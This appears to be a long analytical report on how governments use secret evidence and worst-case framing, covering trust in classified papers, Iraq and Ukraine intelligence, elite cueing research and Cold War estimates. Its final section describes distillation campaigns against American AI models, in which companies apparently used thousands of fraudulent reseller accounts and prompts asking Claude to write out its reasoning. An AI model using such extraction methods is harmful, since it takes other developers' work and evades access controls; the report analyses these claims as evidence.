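In the second study, the researchers used two real government papers from 1995, one from the State Department and one from the National Security Council, that took opposite sides on whether the United States should try to stop a sale of fighter jets between two other countries. According to the researchers' description, quoted in Schneier's *Secret Information Is More Trusted*, they told each participant that one paper had once been classified and the other had always been public, choosing at random which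 was which. Most participants thought the "classified" paper was more accurate and better reasoned. Because the labels were assigned at random, the quality of the writing cannot explain the preference.

In the third experiment, people rated the same National Security Council document more highly when they thought it was secret. They also judged other people's decisions more favorably when those decisions relied on secret information.

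These results show that the label matters, but they are a weak guide to how much it matters in a debate about war. The participants had nothing at stake and could read the papers themselves, while voters usually get a sentence or two from an official. Voters have less information besides the label, which could strengthen its effect, but they also know who is speaking and may distrust that person. A preference between two papers on an old arms sale does not show that secrecy could persuade someone to support an invasion.

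Governments spend heavily to collect and protect secrets, so a secret report may on average be better than a public one. But the National Intelligence University (2021), which trains intelligence officers, published a paper saying that American intelligence agencies strongly prefer classified information to open sources, and that this sometimes makes their work less accurate. In early 2003, the public reports of United Nations inspectors were a better guide to Iraq's weapons than the secret estimate.

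Later studies did not repeat the three experiments, but they suggest that the effect of secrecy depends on how people encounter it. *Unnamed but Reassuring* (2024) uses two survey experiments on nationally representative samples to argue that statements by unnamed officials can raise support for military force, because people infer that the policy is succeeding. In Nyhan (2021), by contrast, complete documents reduced Dartmouth undergraduates' belief in a conspiracy theory, while the same documents with apparent redactions reduced it less or not at all.

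A possible explanation is that black bars remind readers that someone is withholding information, and a clean summary does not. If so, officials are more likely to be believed when they publish a clean summary instead of a censored original. The CIA issued a clean summary in October 2002 and released the censored original only when outsiders asked for it in 2004.

### The warnings about Ukraine

American officials relied on secret evidence again in the winter of 2021–22, and their main claim proved right. On December 3, 2021, the Washington Post reported an American intelligence finding that Russia was planning an offensive against Ukraine with up to 175,000 troops, perhaps as soon as early 2022. Over the next weeks officials declassified further warnings, including one that Russia would stage an incident as a pretext. Moscow denied that it planned to invade. On February 18 President Joe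 Biden said he was convinced that Vladimir Putin had decided to invade, and six days later Russian forces attacked.

Outsiders could check much of the claim about Russian capability. Commercial satellite companies published pictures of the camps near the border, and ordinary Russians posted videos of trains loaded with tanks. When Moscow announced in mid-February 2022 that some units were going home, journalists could look for signs that they had left. Secretary of State Colin Powell had also shown satellite pictures to the United Nations in 2003, but his audience had to take his word for what the trucks and buildings were for. In the University of Chicago's *When governments share their secrets and when they don't*, political scientist Austin Carson describes that speech as a kind of theater.

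The claims about Russian intentions were harder to check. On February 3 a State Department spokesman, Ned Price, said that Russia was planning to film a fake Ukrainian attack. When Matt Lee of the Associated Press asked for evidence, Price answered that his own statement was the declassified information. Lee was right to press him, because Price was asking reporters to trust the government much as Powell had. No such film became public. But on February 18 Russian-backed leaders in eastern Ukraine released videos ordering an urgent evacuation, and independent researchers found from data in the files that the leaders had recorded them two days earlier. That supported the broader warning about a staged pretext.

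Allies who could see the same troops disagreed about what Putin would do. General Thierry Burkhard, the head of the French armed forces, said after the invasion that French intelligence had thought conquering Ukraine would do Russia too much damage. The Americans correctly predicted the invasion, but many of them expected Kyiv to fall within days.

The warnings about Ukraine could also soon be tested, while no number of empty searches could disprove the claim that Iraq had hidden its weapons. The test was not quite fair to skeptics, though, because if Putin had held back, American officials could have said that exposing his plan had deterred him.

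### Checking without giving away the source

The main objection to disclosure is that a government can lose its sources. In 1927 British ministers read out decoded Soviet telegrams in Parliament to justify breaking off relations with Moscow. The Soviets then changed to a cipher that British codebreakers could not read. Secrecy also lets advisers speak frankly to the people in power, according to an essay in War on the Rocks, an online magazine on defense policy.

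These are good reasons to withhold raw intelligence, but they seldom justify hiding a dissent. The Iraqis would have learned little about American spying from reading that the Air Force thought their drones were for reconnaissance. The White House released that dissent in July 2003, nine months after Congress voted, without apparent harm. A government that publishes part of a secret estimate could nearly always include the confidence levels and the names of the dissenting agencies.

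The public seems willing to accept the argument about sources. *Public Reactions to Secret Negotiations in International Politics* reports a survey experiment in which people generally disliked secret talks but found them more acceptable when they involved sensitive information than when the government wanted to avoid criticism at home. Officials who want to avoid criticism therefore have a reason to say they are protecting sensitive information.

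An outside reviewer with a security clearance can tell a well-supported secret claim from an exaggerated one. Since the intelligence failure over Iraq, a directive has required American analysts to describe the quality of their sources and to separate evidence from assumptions, and an ombudsman checks whether they do, according to *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*. But those rules cover only intelligence reports, and much of the exaggeration about Iraq was in officials' speeches. Outside review can fail too, as it did with Team B, because reviewers chosen for their opinions will probably confirm them.

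Reviewers can also score old predictions without revealing what they were about. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average of (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the probability the analyst gave and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. An analyst who gives ten events a 90 percent chance and sees nine of them happen scores (9 × 0.01 + 0.81) ÷ 10 = 0.09, while always saying 50 percent scores 0.25. An agency could publish its average each year and keep every forecast secret. David Mandel and Alan Barnes showed in 2014 that this was practical by scoring 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports.

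Scoring judgments works best for events that everyone can see, such as an invasion. Nobody could have scored the judgment that Iraq had biological weapons until someone had searched the country, and by then the war had begun.

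## Do people follow their political leaders on foreign threats?

Most voters will never read an intelligence estimate, and few could check one if they did. Many instead form their opinions by following leaders or experts they trust, which is called elite cueing. Experiments show that people often do this, especially on subjects they know little about. It is harder to show that cueing produced the majority for war with Iraq, because most studies of that episode found only correlations and many Americans had wanted Saddam Hussein removed years before the campaign for war began.

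### How a message changes a mind

The standard account of elite cueing comes from the political scientist John Zaller's 1992 book *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion*. Zaller starts from the premise that people differ greatly in how much attention they pay to politics, and so in how much they hear from leaders. According to the Social Science Research Council's summary, he also argues that people can judge a message critically only if they know something about politics, and that they rarely have fixed opinions on particular issues, so they answer pollsters by putting together the ideas that come to mind first.

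A message persuades someone only if she hears it and accepts it. Suppose an attentive voter has a 90 percent chance of hearing a warning about a foreign danger. She accepts it 70 percent of the time if it comes from her own party's leaders, but 10 percent of the time if only the other party's leaders give it. The chance that it persuades her is 0.9 × 0.7 = 63 percent if her own party's leaders give it and 0.9 × 0.1 = 9 percent if only the other party's do. An inattentive voter has a 20 percent chance of hearing the warning. She doesn't notice which party it came from and accepts it half the time, so her chance of being persuaded is 0.2 × 0.5 = 10 percent either way.

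If leaders of both parties give the warning, attentive people in both parties accept it and opinion converges. If the leaders disagree, attentive Democrats and Republicans move apart while inattentive people barely change. Zaller calls the first pattern the mainstream effect and the second the polarization effect. His chapter *The mainstream and polarization effects* begins with President Richard Nixon's 1971 decision to impose wage and price controls, which reversed his own administration's policy but immediately won praise from commentators across the political spectrum. In Zaller's model, well-informed people are the most likely to follow their own side, because they are listening to it.

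In *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out* (2012), Zaller still considered his model sound but thought he had underestimated the force of opinions that elites cannot easily shape.

### Party leaders and war

In *Assuming the Costs of War* (2007), the political scientist Adam Berinsky applied Zaller's model to surveys from the Second World War and the Iraq War. He found that public support for these wars depended more on whether political leaders were divided than on people's own weighing of costs and benefits. Many scholars and policymakers think that the public turns against a war when its costs grow too high for its benefits, but Berinsky found little evidence that people make this calculation.

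Berinsky also ran an experiment in June 2006 about a hypothetical American intervention in South Korea. Party cues affected people's support for intervening, but information about casualties made no statistically significant difference. In *Mapping the Boundaries of Elite Cues*, Guisinger and Saunders (2016) caution that he ran the experiment at a low point of the Iraq War, and that Democrats and Republicans were far apart whatever he told them.

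In a passage quoted by MIT's political science department, Berinsky says that support for war mostly followed partisan and group conflict at home, but that the direct attacks at Pearl Harbor and on September 11 also affected it. The campaign for war with Iraq came a year after September 11, so the influence of leaders there is hard to separate from that of events.

### Did Bush's speeches create the majority for war?

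When the invasion of Iraq began in March 2003, more than 70 percent of Americans supported it. Gershkoff and Kushner (2005), in *Shaping Public Opinion*, attribute this mainly to the way President Bush connected Iraq with September 11. He never publicly blamed Hussein for the attacks, but he mentioned Iraq and terrorism in the same paragraph in 12 of the 13 speeches they coded from September 12, 2002, to May 2003, and in the same sentence in ten of them.

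Gershkoff and Kushner also coded 35 front-page *New York Times* stories that followed Bush's speeches. Thirty quoted the administration, 12 quoted Democrats, and few questioned whether Iraq belonged in the war on terrorism. They see this as Zaller's mainstream pattern. That fits the debate over Iraq's ties to terrorists, but Democratic leaders were divided about the war itself. In October 2002, 58 percent of Senate Democrats and 39 percent of House Democrats voted to authorize it.

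The best evidence that officials changed minds comes from a *Los Angeles Times* poll that interviewed the same people before and after Colin Powell's speech to the United Nations. After the State of the Union address in January 2003, 38 percent said officials had provided enough evidence to connect Hussein with al-Qaeda. When the pollsters reinterviewed 809 people on February 7 and 8, after the speech, 68 percent said so. Nearly all the increase came from Democrats.

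Interviewing the same people twice is better than comparing two separate samples, but the speech could have reached everyone the pollsters interviewed, so they had no comparison group. Powell also presented what looked like evidence, including satellite pictures. A Democrat who changed her mind may have trusted Powell, or she may have weighed the material he showed, with no way of knowing it was poor.

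Gershkoff and Kushner's other findings are weaker. About 9 percent of Americans said the State of the Union address had persuaded them to support the war, and 10 percent said the same of Powell's speech, but these are people's own accounts of why they changed their minds. People who followed news about Iraq closely were about 15 percent more likely to support an invasion than people who did not follow it at all, though people who already wanted the war may have followed the news more closely.

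Gershkoff and Kushner also argue that Bush sold the war mainly as a response to terrorism. They counted an average of 12.2 references to terrorism per speech and 2.3 to weapons of mass destruction. But they seem to have counted weapons only when he said "weapons of mass destruction" or "weapons of mass murder," which would miss the warnings about "chemical agents" and "lethal viruses" in his 2003 State of the Union address.

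*When Osama Became Saddam*, a study of the same campaign, describes how officials stopped mentioning Osama bin Laden in early 2002 and increasingly linked Hussein with terrorism. According to its abstract, several polls had found by September 2002 that most Americans thought Hussein was personally responsible for the September 11 attacks. Because these polls were taken after the rhetoric changed, they cannot show when people began to believe this.

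### False beliefs and the news

In *Misperceptions, the Media, and the Iraq War*, Kull, Ramsay and Lewis (2003) polled 3,334 Americans between June and September 2003, after the invasion. Forty-eight percent thought the United States had found clear evidence in Iraq that Hussein was working closely with al-Qaeda, 22 percent thought it had found weapons of mass destruction, and 25 percent thought most people in the world favored the war. All three beliefs were false. Of the 1,362 people asked about all three, 60 percent held at least one.

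The share of people who held at least one of the false beliefs ranged from 80 percent of Fox News viewers to 23 percent of the public broadcasting audience, according to WARC, an advertising research company that summarized the findings. It was 71 percent for CBS, 61 percent for ABC, 55 percent for both NBC and CNN, and 47 percent for people who relied on print. Support for the war rose with the number of false beliefs, from 23 percent among people who held none to 53 percent with one, 78 percent with two and 86 percent with all three.

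Both patterns are correlations. People who supported the war may have assumed that the army had found the weapons, and people who liked Bush may have preferred Fox. Kull and colleagues found that the link with Fox remained after they controlled for other factors, but controls cannot fully account for why someone chose a channel. In a release excerpted by Global Policy Forum, they note that many people who did not support Bush also held the false beliefs, so partisanship does not fully explain them.

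Fox viewers who paid more attention to the news were more likely to hold false beliefs, while newspaper readers who paid more attention were less likely to. Zaller's model predicts this if the two audiences were hearing different messages, but it would also happen if the war's strongest supporters watched Fox the most. In either case, people who thought the United States had found the weapons were not following the evidence, because the weapons did not exist.

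### Americans who already wanted Hussein gone

In 1998, three years before September 11, a majority of Americans told pollsters they supported removing Saddam Hussein, with ground troops if necessary. Jon Western, a political scientist who wrote a book on how presidents sell wars, cited this on the blog Duck of Minerva ten years after the invasion. He called it "intellectually sloppy" to explain support for the war by manipulation alone, because an argument for war has to fit what people already believe. According to his 2005 article *The War over Iraq*, the administration had public support in the months after September 11, at least hypothetically, but thought it would be hard to sustain without a public campaign.

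This is a good argument that Bush did not create the majority from nothing, but leaders may still have helped shape Americans' view of Hussein. Politicians of both parties had described him as a threat for a decade, and Zaller's model predicts that such agreement will produce a broad consensus. But Americans had also seen Hussein invade Kuwait, and could judge the threat from that without a politician's help.

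The campaign seems to have changed the conditions on which people would support a war more than their view of Hussein. In a Chicago Council on Foreign Relations poll of June 2002, cited by Kull and colleagues, 65 percent said the United States should invade only with United Nations approval and allied support, 20 percent would have invaded alone, and 13 percent opposed invading. In late February 2003, 64 percent still told CBS the country should wait for the United Nations. The Security Council never approved the war, but most Americans supported it once Bush had decided on it.

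Gershkoff and Kushner cite other polls in which 55 percent supported the war even without United Nations authorization, so the answers depended on the date and wording of the question. They attribute about nine points of the final support to the tendency to rally behind a president in a crisis. Sarah Maxey (2025), a political scientist who studies the legacies of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, worries less about public opinion itself than about how elites "strategically misuse or bypass public consent."

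A simple theory of cueing doesn't easily explain the views of Democratic voters. Many opposed the Iraq war throughout the months before it, although few of their leaders spoke against it. Danny Hayes and Matt Guardino, whose paper is quoted by the political science website Good Authority, think some of these voters were following foreign critics whose objections were widely reported. Their explanation keeps cueing but adds foreigners to the leaders people follow.

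Joshua Kertzer and Thomas Zeitzoff make the broader, bottom-up argument that people also follow their peers and their own dispositions. A Democrat who disliked war, or whose friends did, could have opposed the invasion without hearing from any foreign minister. Researchers cannot easily use ordinary polls to tell these explanations apart, because people who dislike war are also more likely to listen to its critics.

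### When the messenger matters

Guisinger and Saunders think scholars disagree about cues partly because most of them test one issue at a time. In 2012 they put nine questions about international issues to about 2,000 Americans. Everyone read a short description of each issue, and everyone outside the control group also read that experts took a certain position. The position on each issue stayed the same, but Guisinger and Saunders randomly attributed it to experts with no stated party, Democratic experts or Republican experts.

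The table shows the share of Democrats who agreed with the experts on four of the questions, calculated from the coefficients Guisinger and Saunders report. Most differences of seven points or less could be due to chance.

| Experts' position | No experts mentioned | Experts with no stated party | Democratic experts | Republican experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do not retaliate against China over its currency | 13% | 36% | 29% | 25% |
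| Intervene in Syria | 13% | 22% | 18% | 14% |
| Shift naval forces toward China | 38% | 45% | 47% | 37% |
| Do not attack Iran's nuclear program | 60% | 63% | 62% | 67% |

On China's currency, few people in either party initially agreed with the experts, and experts could persuade them regardless of party. Republicans responded about as strongly to Democratic experts as to Republican ones. On Iran, the parties were already far apart, with 60 percent of Democrats and only 22 percent of Republicans opposed to an airstrike. Republicans became noticeably more willing to oppose one only when the advice came from Republican experts, and even that effect was barely distinguishable from chance. When Republicans read that Democratic experts favored shifting naval forces toward China, they became somewhat more likely to oppose the move.

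Guisinger and Saunders conclude that information matters most on issues that have not yet divided the parties, while the messenger's party matters most on issues that have. But the information they tested was that experts held a certain view, so people who accepted it were still following someone else's lead. The largest change in the table was toward leaving China alone, which suggests that experts can calm people as well as alarm them. This would be harder in a real debate, because people would also hear from someone who disagreed.

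### What fear of China gains and costs

Americans have since become much more hostile to China. Rosenberg cites Pew surveys in which unfavorable views rose from 35 percent in 2005 to 82 percent in 2022. In Gallup's polls, unfavorable views stayed between 45 and 59 percent from 1989 to 2018 and reached 84 percent in 2023. Over the same period, leaders of both parties came to agree that China was the country's main rival, and under Zaller's model public opinion should then converge. But the pandemic and Xi Jinping's consolidation of power also happened in these years, so the trend alone cannot show whether people were following their leaders or reacting to events.

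Politicians have gained from appealing to fear of China. In 2018, Representative Ted Yoho, a Republican who had first run for Congress to get rid of foreign aid, backed a new agency to finance development abroad and said his change of mind was "all about China." Senator Todd Young warned that America could fall behind China when he argued for the CHIPS and Science Act, which subsidizes American chipmaking.

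Leaders who raise an alarm can also come under pressure to adopt policies they doubt. After Truman warned of communism across the globe in 1947, Republicans demanded that he do more for the Chinese Nationalists, who were losing a civil war to the Communists. He thought this would be "pouring money down a rat hole," but in 1948 he approved aid to protect his plans for Europe. Raising an alarm may also harm other people. Rosenberg cites one research center's count that hate crimes against Asian Americans rose 339 percent in 2021, after Trump had blamed China for COVID-19, though the pandemic might have caused some of that increase without him.

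A foreign threat doesn't reliably unite the country either. Rosenberg describes a study that found that American reactions to outside threats have mostly reflected existing divisions, and that a president's gain in approval may last only a week or two. Another study found that threats can reduce polarization when they are vivid and both parties describe them the same way, but that people then become more willing to support breaking international law.

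Most Americans have not accepted that hostility to China should lead to war. In a 2023 poll, 78 percent wanted leaders to focus more on avoiding a military conflict with China, and 22 percent on preparing for one. This is some evidence that people can adopt their leaders' view of a rival without adopting the most aggressive policy toward it. But most Americans also wanted United Nations approval before an invasion of Iraq, and many dropped that condition once the president acted.

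### Telling a cue from evidence

Leaders usually present evidence when they ask for support, so a poll taken after a speech can seldom show whether people responded to the evidence or to the leader. The clearest sign that people are following a leader is that opinion changes when only the source of a message changes, as it did in Guisinger and Saunders's experiments. Outside an experiment, the closest equivalent is a leader who reverses his position while the facts stay the same, as Nixon did on price controls. If attentive members of his party reverse theirs within weeks, and more sharply than inattentive members, they are probably following him.

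A case where the facts changed but leaders kept their positions would test whether people follow the evidence instead. The failure to find weapons in Iraq came close to this. Between May and November 2003, the share of Americans who thought the war had been the right decision fell from 68 to 57 percent. The political scientist Gary Jacobson has argued that Democrats turned against the war because the weapons were missing, and the writer at Good Authority thinks this is compatible with people taking cues from their leaders. To tell how much the missing weapons and the cues each mattered, one would need to compare support in each party, month by month, with what that party's leaders were saying. If people were following the evidence, those who had supported the war because of the weapons should have changed their minds regardless of party.

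Pollsters could have tested the effect of Powell's speech more directly by showing one random group his pictures and claims without his name, and giving another group only his assurance that Hussein was working with al-Qaeda. If the assurance alone had persuaded about as many people as the full speech, people were following Powell. If the pictures and claims had done so without his name, people were responding to evidence, even though it was bad.

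## Do governments overestimate threats more often than they miss them?

No existing count settles the question. The missile gap, Team B and the Iraq estimates are famous because the dangers proved smaller than the warnings, so studying them cannot show how often warnings are exaggerated.

The nuclear strategist Albert Wohlstetter made an early version of this objection in *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (1974). He complained that the missile gap had produced a small industry of confessions, articles and doctoral theses, and had convinced people that American officials "invariably" overestimated the Soviet Union. He argued that officials had underestimated it for most of the following decade. Scholars of threat inflation have to account for his evidence and for at least three other missed threats.

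### The first Soviet bomb

In October 1946, the CIA's Office of Reports and Estimates forecast that the Soviets could build an atomic bomb between 1950 and 1953. Steury (2005) writes in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* that the forecast became more precise and less accurate as analysts worked on it. By July 1948 they gave mid-1953 as the most probable date and mid-1950 as the earliest possible one. The Soviets tested a bomb on August 29, 1949. The office had repeated its forecast five days before the test, and Burr (2009), who edited documents on the episode for the National Security Archive, found that it repeated the forecast again three weeks after.

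The analysts thought the Soviets lacked good uranium ore, based on geological surveys from before the war. But an informant at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that it was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month, when the whole United States made three to five tons a year. Such calcium can separate uranium metal from ore, and there was no other use for so much of it. The Soviets could have been making up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month, but the analysts trusted the surveys. In 2002 analysts discounted evidence about Iraq's aluminum tubes in much the same way, although the belief that analysts protected in 1949 was a reassuring one.

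Even their worst-case estimate put the first Soviet bomb too late. In June 1947 they assumed that Soviet progress would match that of the American wartime project, and called January 1950 the "absolute lower limit" for a single bomb. They did not allow for what the Soviets had learned from spies, or from knowing that a bomb would work.

Roscoe Hillenkoetter, the director of the CIA, told Congress that the error was only "a few months." That was true of the earliest date in the forecast, but the most probable date was off by almost four years.

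The same office underestimated a Soviet capability, but it consistently and correctly judged in these years that the Soviets were unlikely to attack the West. After the test, Air Force intelligence overestimated Soviet capability, concluding in October 1949 that the Soviets could already drop atomic bombs on the northwestern United States. They had only a handful of usable weapons by the end of 1951.

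### Fifty-one predictions

Wohlstetter collected every long-range forecast of Soviet missiles and bombers in the defense secretaries' annual statements to Congress from 1962 to 1972. He compared each one with what the Soviets had deployed by the date it covered. He left out short-term forecasts that mostly counted launchers already under construction. Each forecast gave a low and a high figure.

| Soviet force | Predictions | High figure above the actual number | Average midpoint, as a share of the actual number |
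|---|---|---|---|
| ICBMs | 11 | 2 | 67% |
| Submarine-launched missiles | 15 | 3 | 74% |
| Heavy bombers | 14 | 2 | 91% |
| Medium bombers | 11 | 2 | 77% |
| All | 51 | 9 | not given |

The midpoint of the forecast range was too high in only two of 51 predictions. These figures understate the forecasters' errors, because each total included missiles they could already see. Counting only the missiles still to come, Wohlstetter found that the Soviets added about three times as many ICBMs as the midpoints implied.

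He blamed part of the error on embarrassment over the missile gap, which had encouraged a swing to the opposite extreme. He also thought that Americans had attributed their own strategy to Moscow, a complaint Team B repeated in 1976. They assumed that the Soviets would stop at a few hundred missiles because that was enough to destroy American cities. In April 1965 Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, said there was "no indication" that the Soviets were seeking a force as large as the American one. They had about 200 ICBMs then and 570 two years later. When they paused construction, perhaps because of bad weather or because a new model was coming, American officials and newspapers took it as a sign that the program was leveling off.

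Paul C. Warnke, a former Pentagon official who favored arms control, wrote the best-known reply in 1975 and did not dispute Wohlstetter's numbers. He wrote that the two countries were like "apes on a treadmill," and that it made little difference which of them had more missiles. His grandson, Warnke (2019), confirms in *The Wohlstetter-Warnke Debate in Foreign Policy* that he challenged the premise but not the scholarship. That is a reasonable argument about whether extra missiles mattered, but it does not rebut the evidence of underestimates.

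Wohlstetter's evidence has other limits. He used the secretaries' statements instead of National Intelligence Estimates (NIEs), partly because McNamara had said that his high figures exceeded the highest in the NIEs. If so, the highest estimates were lower still, but the secretaries were also politicians arguing for a budget. The 51 predictions are far from independent, since they describe the same few forces year after year, and a single mistaken belief about Soviet aims could have lowered nearly all of them.

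Wohlstetter's choice of years matters too. His series begins in 1962, just after the agencies had cut their missile forecasts. Starting in 1957 would have included the worst overestimates of the Cold War. The series ends in 1972, before the warhead forecasts that Podvig found too high. Wohlstetter thought that officials sometimes overestimate, sometimes underestimate "and sometimes even get it right," and he warned against another swing toward alarm.

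### Iraq in 1990 and Soviet germ weapons

American intelligence also made both errors on Iraq, first underestimating its nuclear program and later overestimating it. By 1989 the agencies presumed that Iraq wanted nuclear explosives, but they did not expect it to have any until the late 1990s. The Federation of American Scientists' *Early Western Assessments* notes that the American target list included two nuclear sites just before the bombing began in January 1991. Inspectors eventually found more than twenty.

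Davis and Kay (1992), in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*, put the program's work force at about 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers, and reported that one factory had brought Iraq within 18 to 30 months of having enough material for a bomb. The Los Angeles Times (1995) reported that Iraq had also begun a crash effort in 1990 to build a bomb by April 1991, using fuel from reactors that international inspectors were monitoring. Experts cited by the Federation of American Scientists thought such a program would have taken six months to two years, so the April date was optimistic, but a bomb in 1992 was possible.

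The Soviet biological weapons program stayed largely hidden for much longer. The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning such weapons in 1972 while beginning a huge expansion of its program, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the main laboratories, defected to Britain. He described a network called Biopreparat, disguised as a commercial organization, in which several thousand scientists and technicians worked on diseases such as anthrax and plague. Wright (2001), in *Vladimir Pasechnik*, credits him with first alerting Western intelligence to the extent of the work. In March 1990 the American and British governments asked Moscow to end the program.

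This miss is harder to judge than the one in 1949 because a fair comparison would need a dated estimate of the program's size from before Pasechnik defected. The danger to Americans was also smaller than the program's size suggests. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014), testimony prepared for a House committee, reports that Soviet bombers could not have carried the weapons to the continental United States apart from Alaska, and that there was no evidence of a germ warhead for an ICBM. Europe and China were the likely targets.

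The Soviets were also overestimating a threat. According to the Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012), historians Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas argue that Moscow increased its production of anthrax weapons because it wrongly believed that the United States was still making them. American intelligence may have encouraged this belief by spreading false stories, and so helped to enlarge a threat that Washington then failed to see.

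### Hits, misses and false alarms

Comparing the two kinds of error requires counting four outcomes: warnings that proved right, warnings that proved wrong, real dangers that nobody warned of, and suspected dangers that were correctly dismissed. Suppose an intelligence service examines 200 suspected dangers, of which 20 are real. It warns of 16 of the real ones and 18 of the 180 that are not. The table gives the numbers, with a historical example of each outcome.

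| | Danger real | Danger absent or much smaller |
|---|---|---|
| **Warning** | Hit: 16 (Ukraine, 2022) | False alarm: 18 (missile gap; Iraq, 2002) |
| **No warning** | Miss: 4 (Soviet bomb, 1949; Iraq, 1990) | Correct reassurance: 162 (no Soviet attack on the West, late 1940s) |

The service's hit rate is 16 ÷ 20 = 80 percent. Its false-alarm rate, the share of harmless cases in which it warned, is 18 ÷ 180 = 10 percent. Both figures are needed because a service could catch every threat by always warning, or avoid every false alarm by never warning.

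Even this fairly good service was wrong in 18 of its 34 warnings, or 53 percent. A historian who studied only its warnings would think it alarmist. Its false alarms also outnumber its misses by more than four to one, largely because most of the suspected dangers were harmless. If 100 of the 200 had been real, the same error rates would have produced 20 misses and only 10 false alarms. Whether governments overestimate threats more often than they miss them therefore depends on how many of the dangers they look at are real, as well as on how well they judge them.

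An intelligence service may also be right to accept many false alarms. If missing a threat does nine times as much harm as a false alarm, the expected harm from warning and from staying silent is equal when the chance of danger is 10 percent (0.9 × 1 = 0.1 × 9). Above that, warning is the better choice, though close to the threshold about nine warnings in ten will prove wrong.

### What officials believe too easily

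*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), by the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman, reports the largest test of how national security officials judge uncertainty. Friedman surveyed 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners who were attending four advanced military education programs. In most classes, over 90 percent took part. Each person estimated the chances that each of 30 to 40 statements was true, such as that NATO's members spend more on defense than the rest of the world combined, for a total of 63,130 judgments.

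The officials were badly overconfident. When they gave a statement a 90 percent chance of being true, it was true about 57 percent of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, worse than the 0.250 they would have scored by answering 50 percent to everything. The statements they thought more likely were true more often, but their overconfidence outweighed that advantage. Two minutes of reading about earlier participants' overconfidence improved the average score from 0.291 to 0.274.

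They also overestimated probabilities more than they underestimated them. Statements to which they gave a 10 percent chance were true 32 percent of the time, an error of 22 points, compared with 33 points at the high end of the scale. To check that the wording of the questions had not caused this, Friedman split some groups in half and gave one half a question and the other half its reverse. One half might estimate the chance that the militant group Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and the other half the chance that ISIS had killed more. The two halves' average estimates should add up to 100 percent. Across 280 questions the sum averaged 110 percent, and it was above 100 for 244 of them.

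Friedman suggests that this bias toward false positives may contribute to threat inflation. It may, but a false positive in his study means believing any false statement, including a comforting one. For example, one question was about the chance that Russia and Ukraine would declare a ceasefire by the end of 2022, and an official who rated it too high was too hopeful. Friedman also recognizes that the bias can lead to too much optimism, since he links it to wars in which both sides expect to win.

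The bias therefore depends on which question people ask. Analysts will lean toward yes whether they ask if Iraq is rebuilding its nuclear program or if it has given the program up. Intelligence agencies exist to look for dangers, so they probably ask the alarming question more often, which would tilt them toward false alarms. But Friedman did not test this. His surveys also measured quick intuitions, not formal estimates that go through weeks of drafting and review.

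Friedman summarizes studies that scored real intelligence judgments and got mixed results. Mandel and Barnes, who scored the Canadian forecasts, found them underconfident. Nicholas Miller found that 199 judgments about nuclear proliferation in American NIEs were overconfident at first and improved over time. Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner scored 99 forecasts by American analysts and found overconfidence on some subjects and underconfidence on others. All three studies measured whether analysts were too sure of themselves, not whether they were too alarmed. An analyst who was certain in 1948 that the Soviets were years from a bomb was overconfident but underestimated the threat.

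Scholars could estimate how common threat inflation is by listing many questions before the answers are known, including those on which the agencies were reassuring, and then comparing what officials told the public with what the evidence supported. Without such a count, the theory gives no grounds for assuming that a new warning is probably exaggerated. It can still explain how exaggeration happens, because documents show this in individual cases. For example, the CIA's public paper on Iraq left out doubts that were in the classified estimate, and this is true however many other warnings that year were sound.

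## Do worst-case framing and secret evidence fit the claims about theft of frontier AI?

American officials and AI companies say that China is stealing frontier AI, the most capable AI models at a given time. They use "stealing" for several different acts. In distillation, Chinese companies question American models and train their own models on the answers. A Google engineer took confidential documents from the company. A spy or hacker might copy a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and so obtain the model itself. Others simply assert that Chinese spies already work inside American AI companies.

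The distillation claims rest largely on secret evidence, since almost everything the public knows about the campaigns comes from logs that the accusing companies hold. There is still good reason to believe the campaigns took place. Worst-case framing is more common in claims about the consequences of distillation and about weights and spies. Of these accusations, a jury has tested only the one against the engineer.

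### What the companies saw in their logs

On February 23, 2026, Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, accused three Chinese companies of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies used resellers, whose networks opened a new account whenever Anthropic closed one. MiniMax held over 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot AI over 3.4 million, and DeepSeek, the best known of the three, a little over 150,000, or about 1 percent.

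Anthropic recognized the campaigns by their pattern. Any customer might ask Claude to act as a data analyst, but coordinated accounts were sending variations of that prompt tens of thousands of times. Some prompts asked Claude to imagine and write out the reasoning behind an answer it had already given, which would help train another model to reason through problems. Anthropic attributed the campaigns to the companies with "high confidence," based on IP addresses, data attached to the requests and, in some cases, partners who had seen the same activity. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, nearly half of MiniMax's traffic moved to that model within 24 hours.

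Anthropic wrote that it was publishing to "make the evidence available to everyone with a stake in the outcome." But it published only totals, descriptions and one approximate example of a prompt. Outsiders cannot tell from these how it linked an account to a company, or how many suspicious accounts turned out to be innocent. Anthropic has reasons to withhold the logs, because they probably contain other customers' data and publishing them would show distillers how it caught them.

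Other companies reported similar campaigns. OpenAI told a House committee in February that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security. Google described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts but did not say who ran it. In June Anthropic told the Senate that Alibaba had used about 25,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026).

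On April 23, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote in a White House memorandum, NSTM-4, that "foreign entities, principally based in China" were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distill American models. On September 8 the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published a joint advisory that added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three companies Anthropic had named in February. The agencies wrote that since at least late 2024 the six companies had extracted billions of tokens, the short pieces of text that AI models process.

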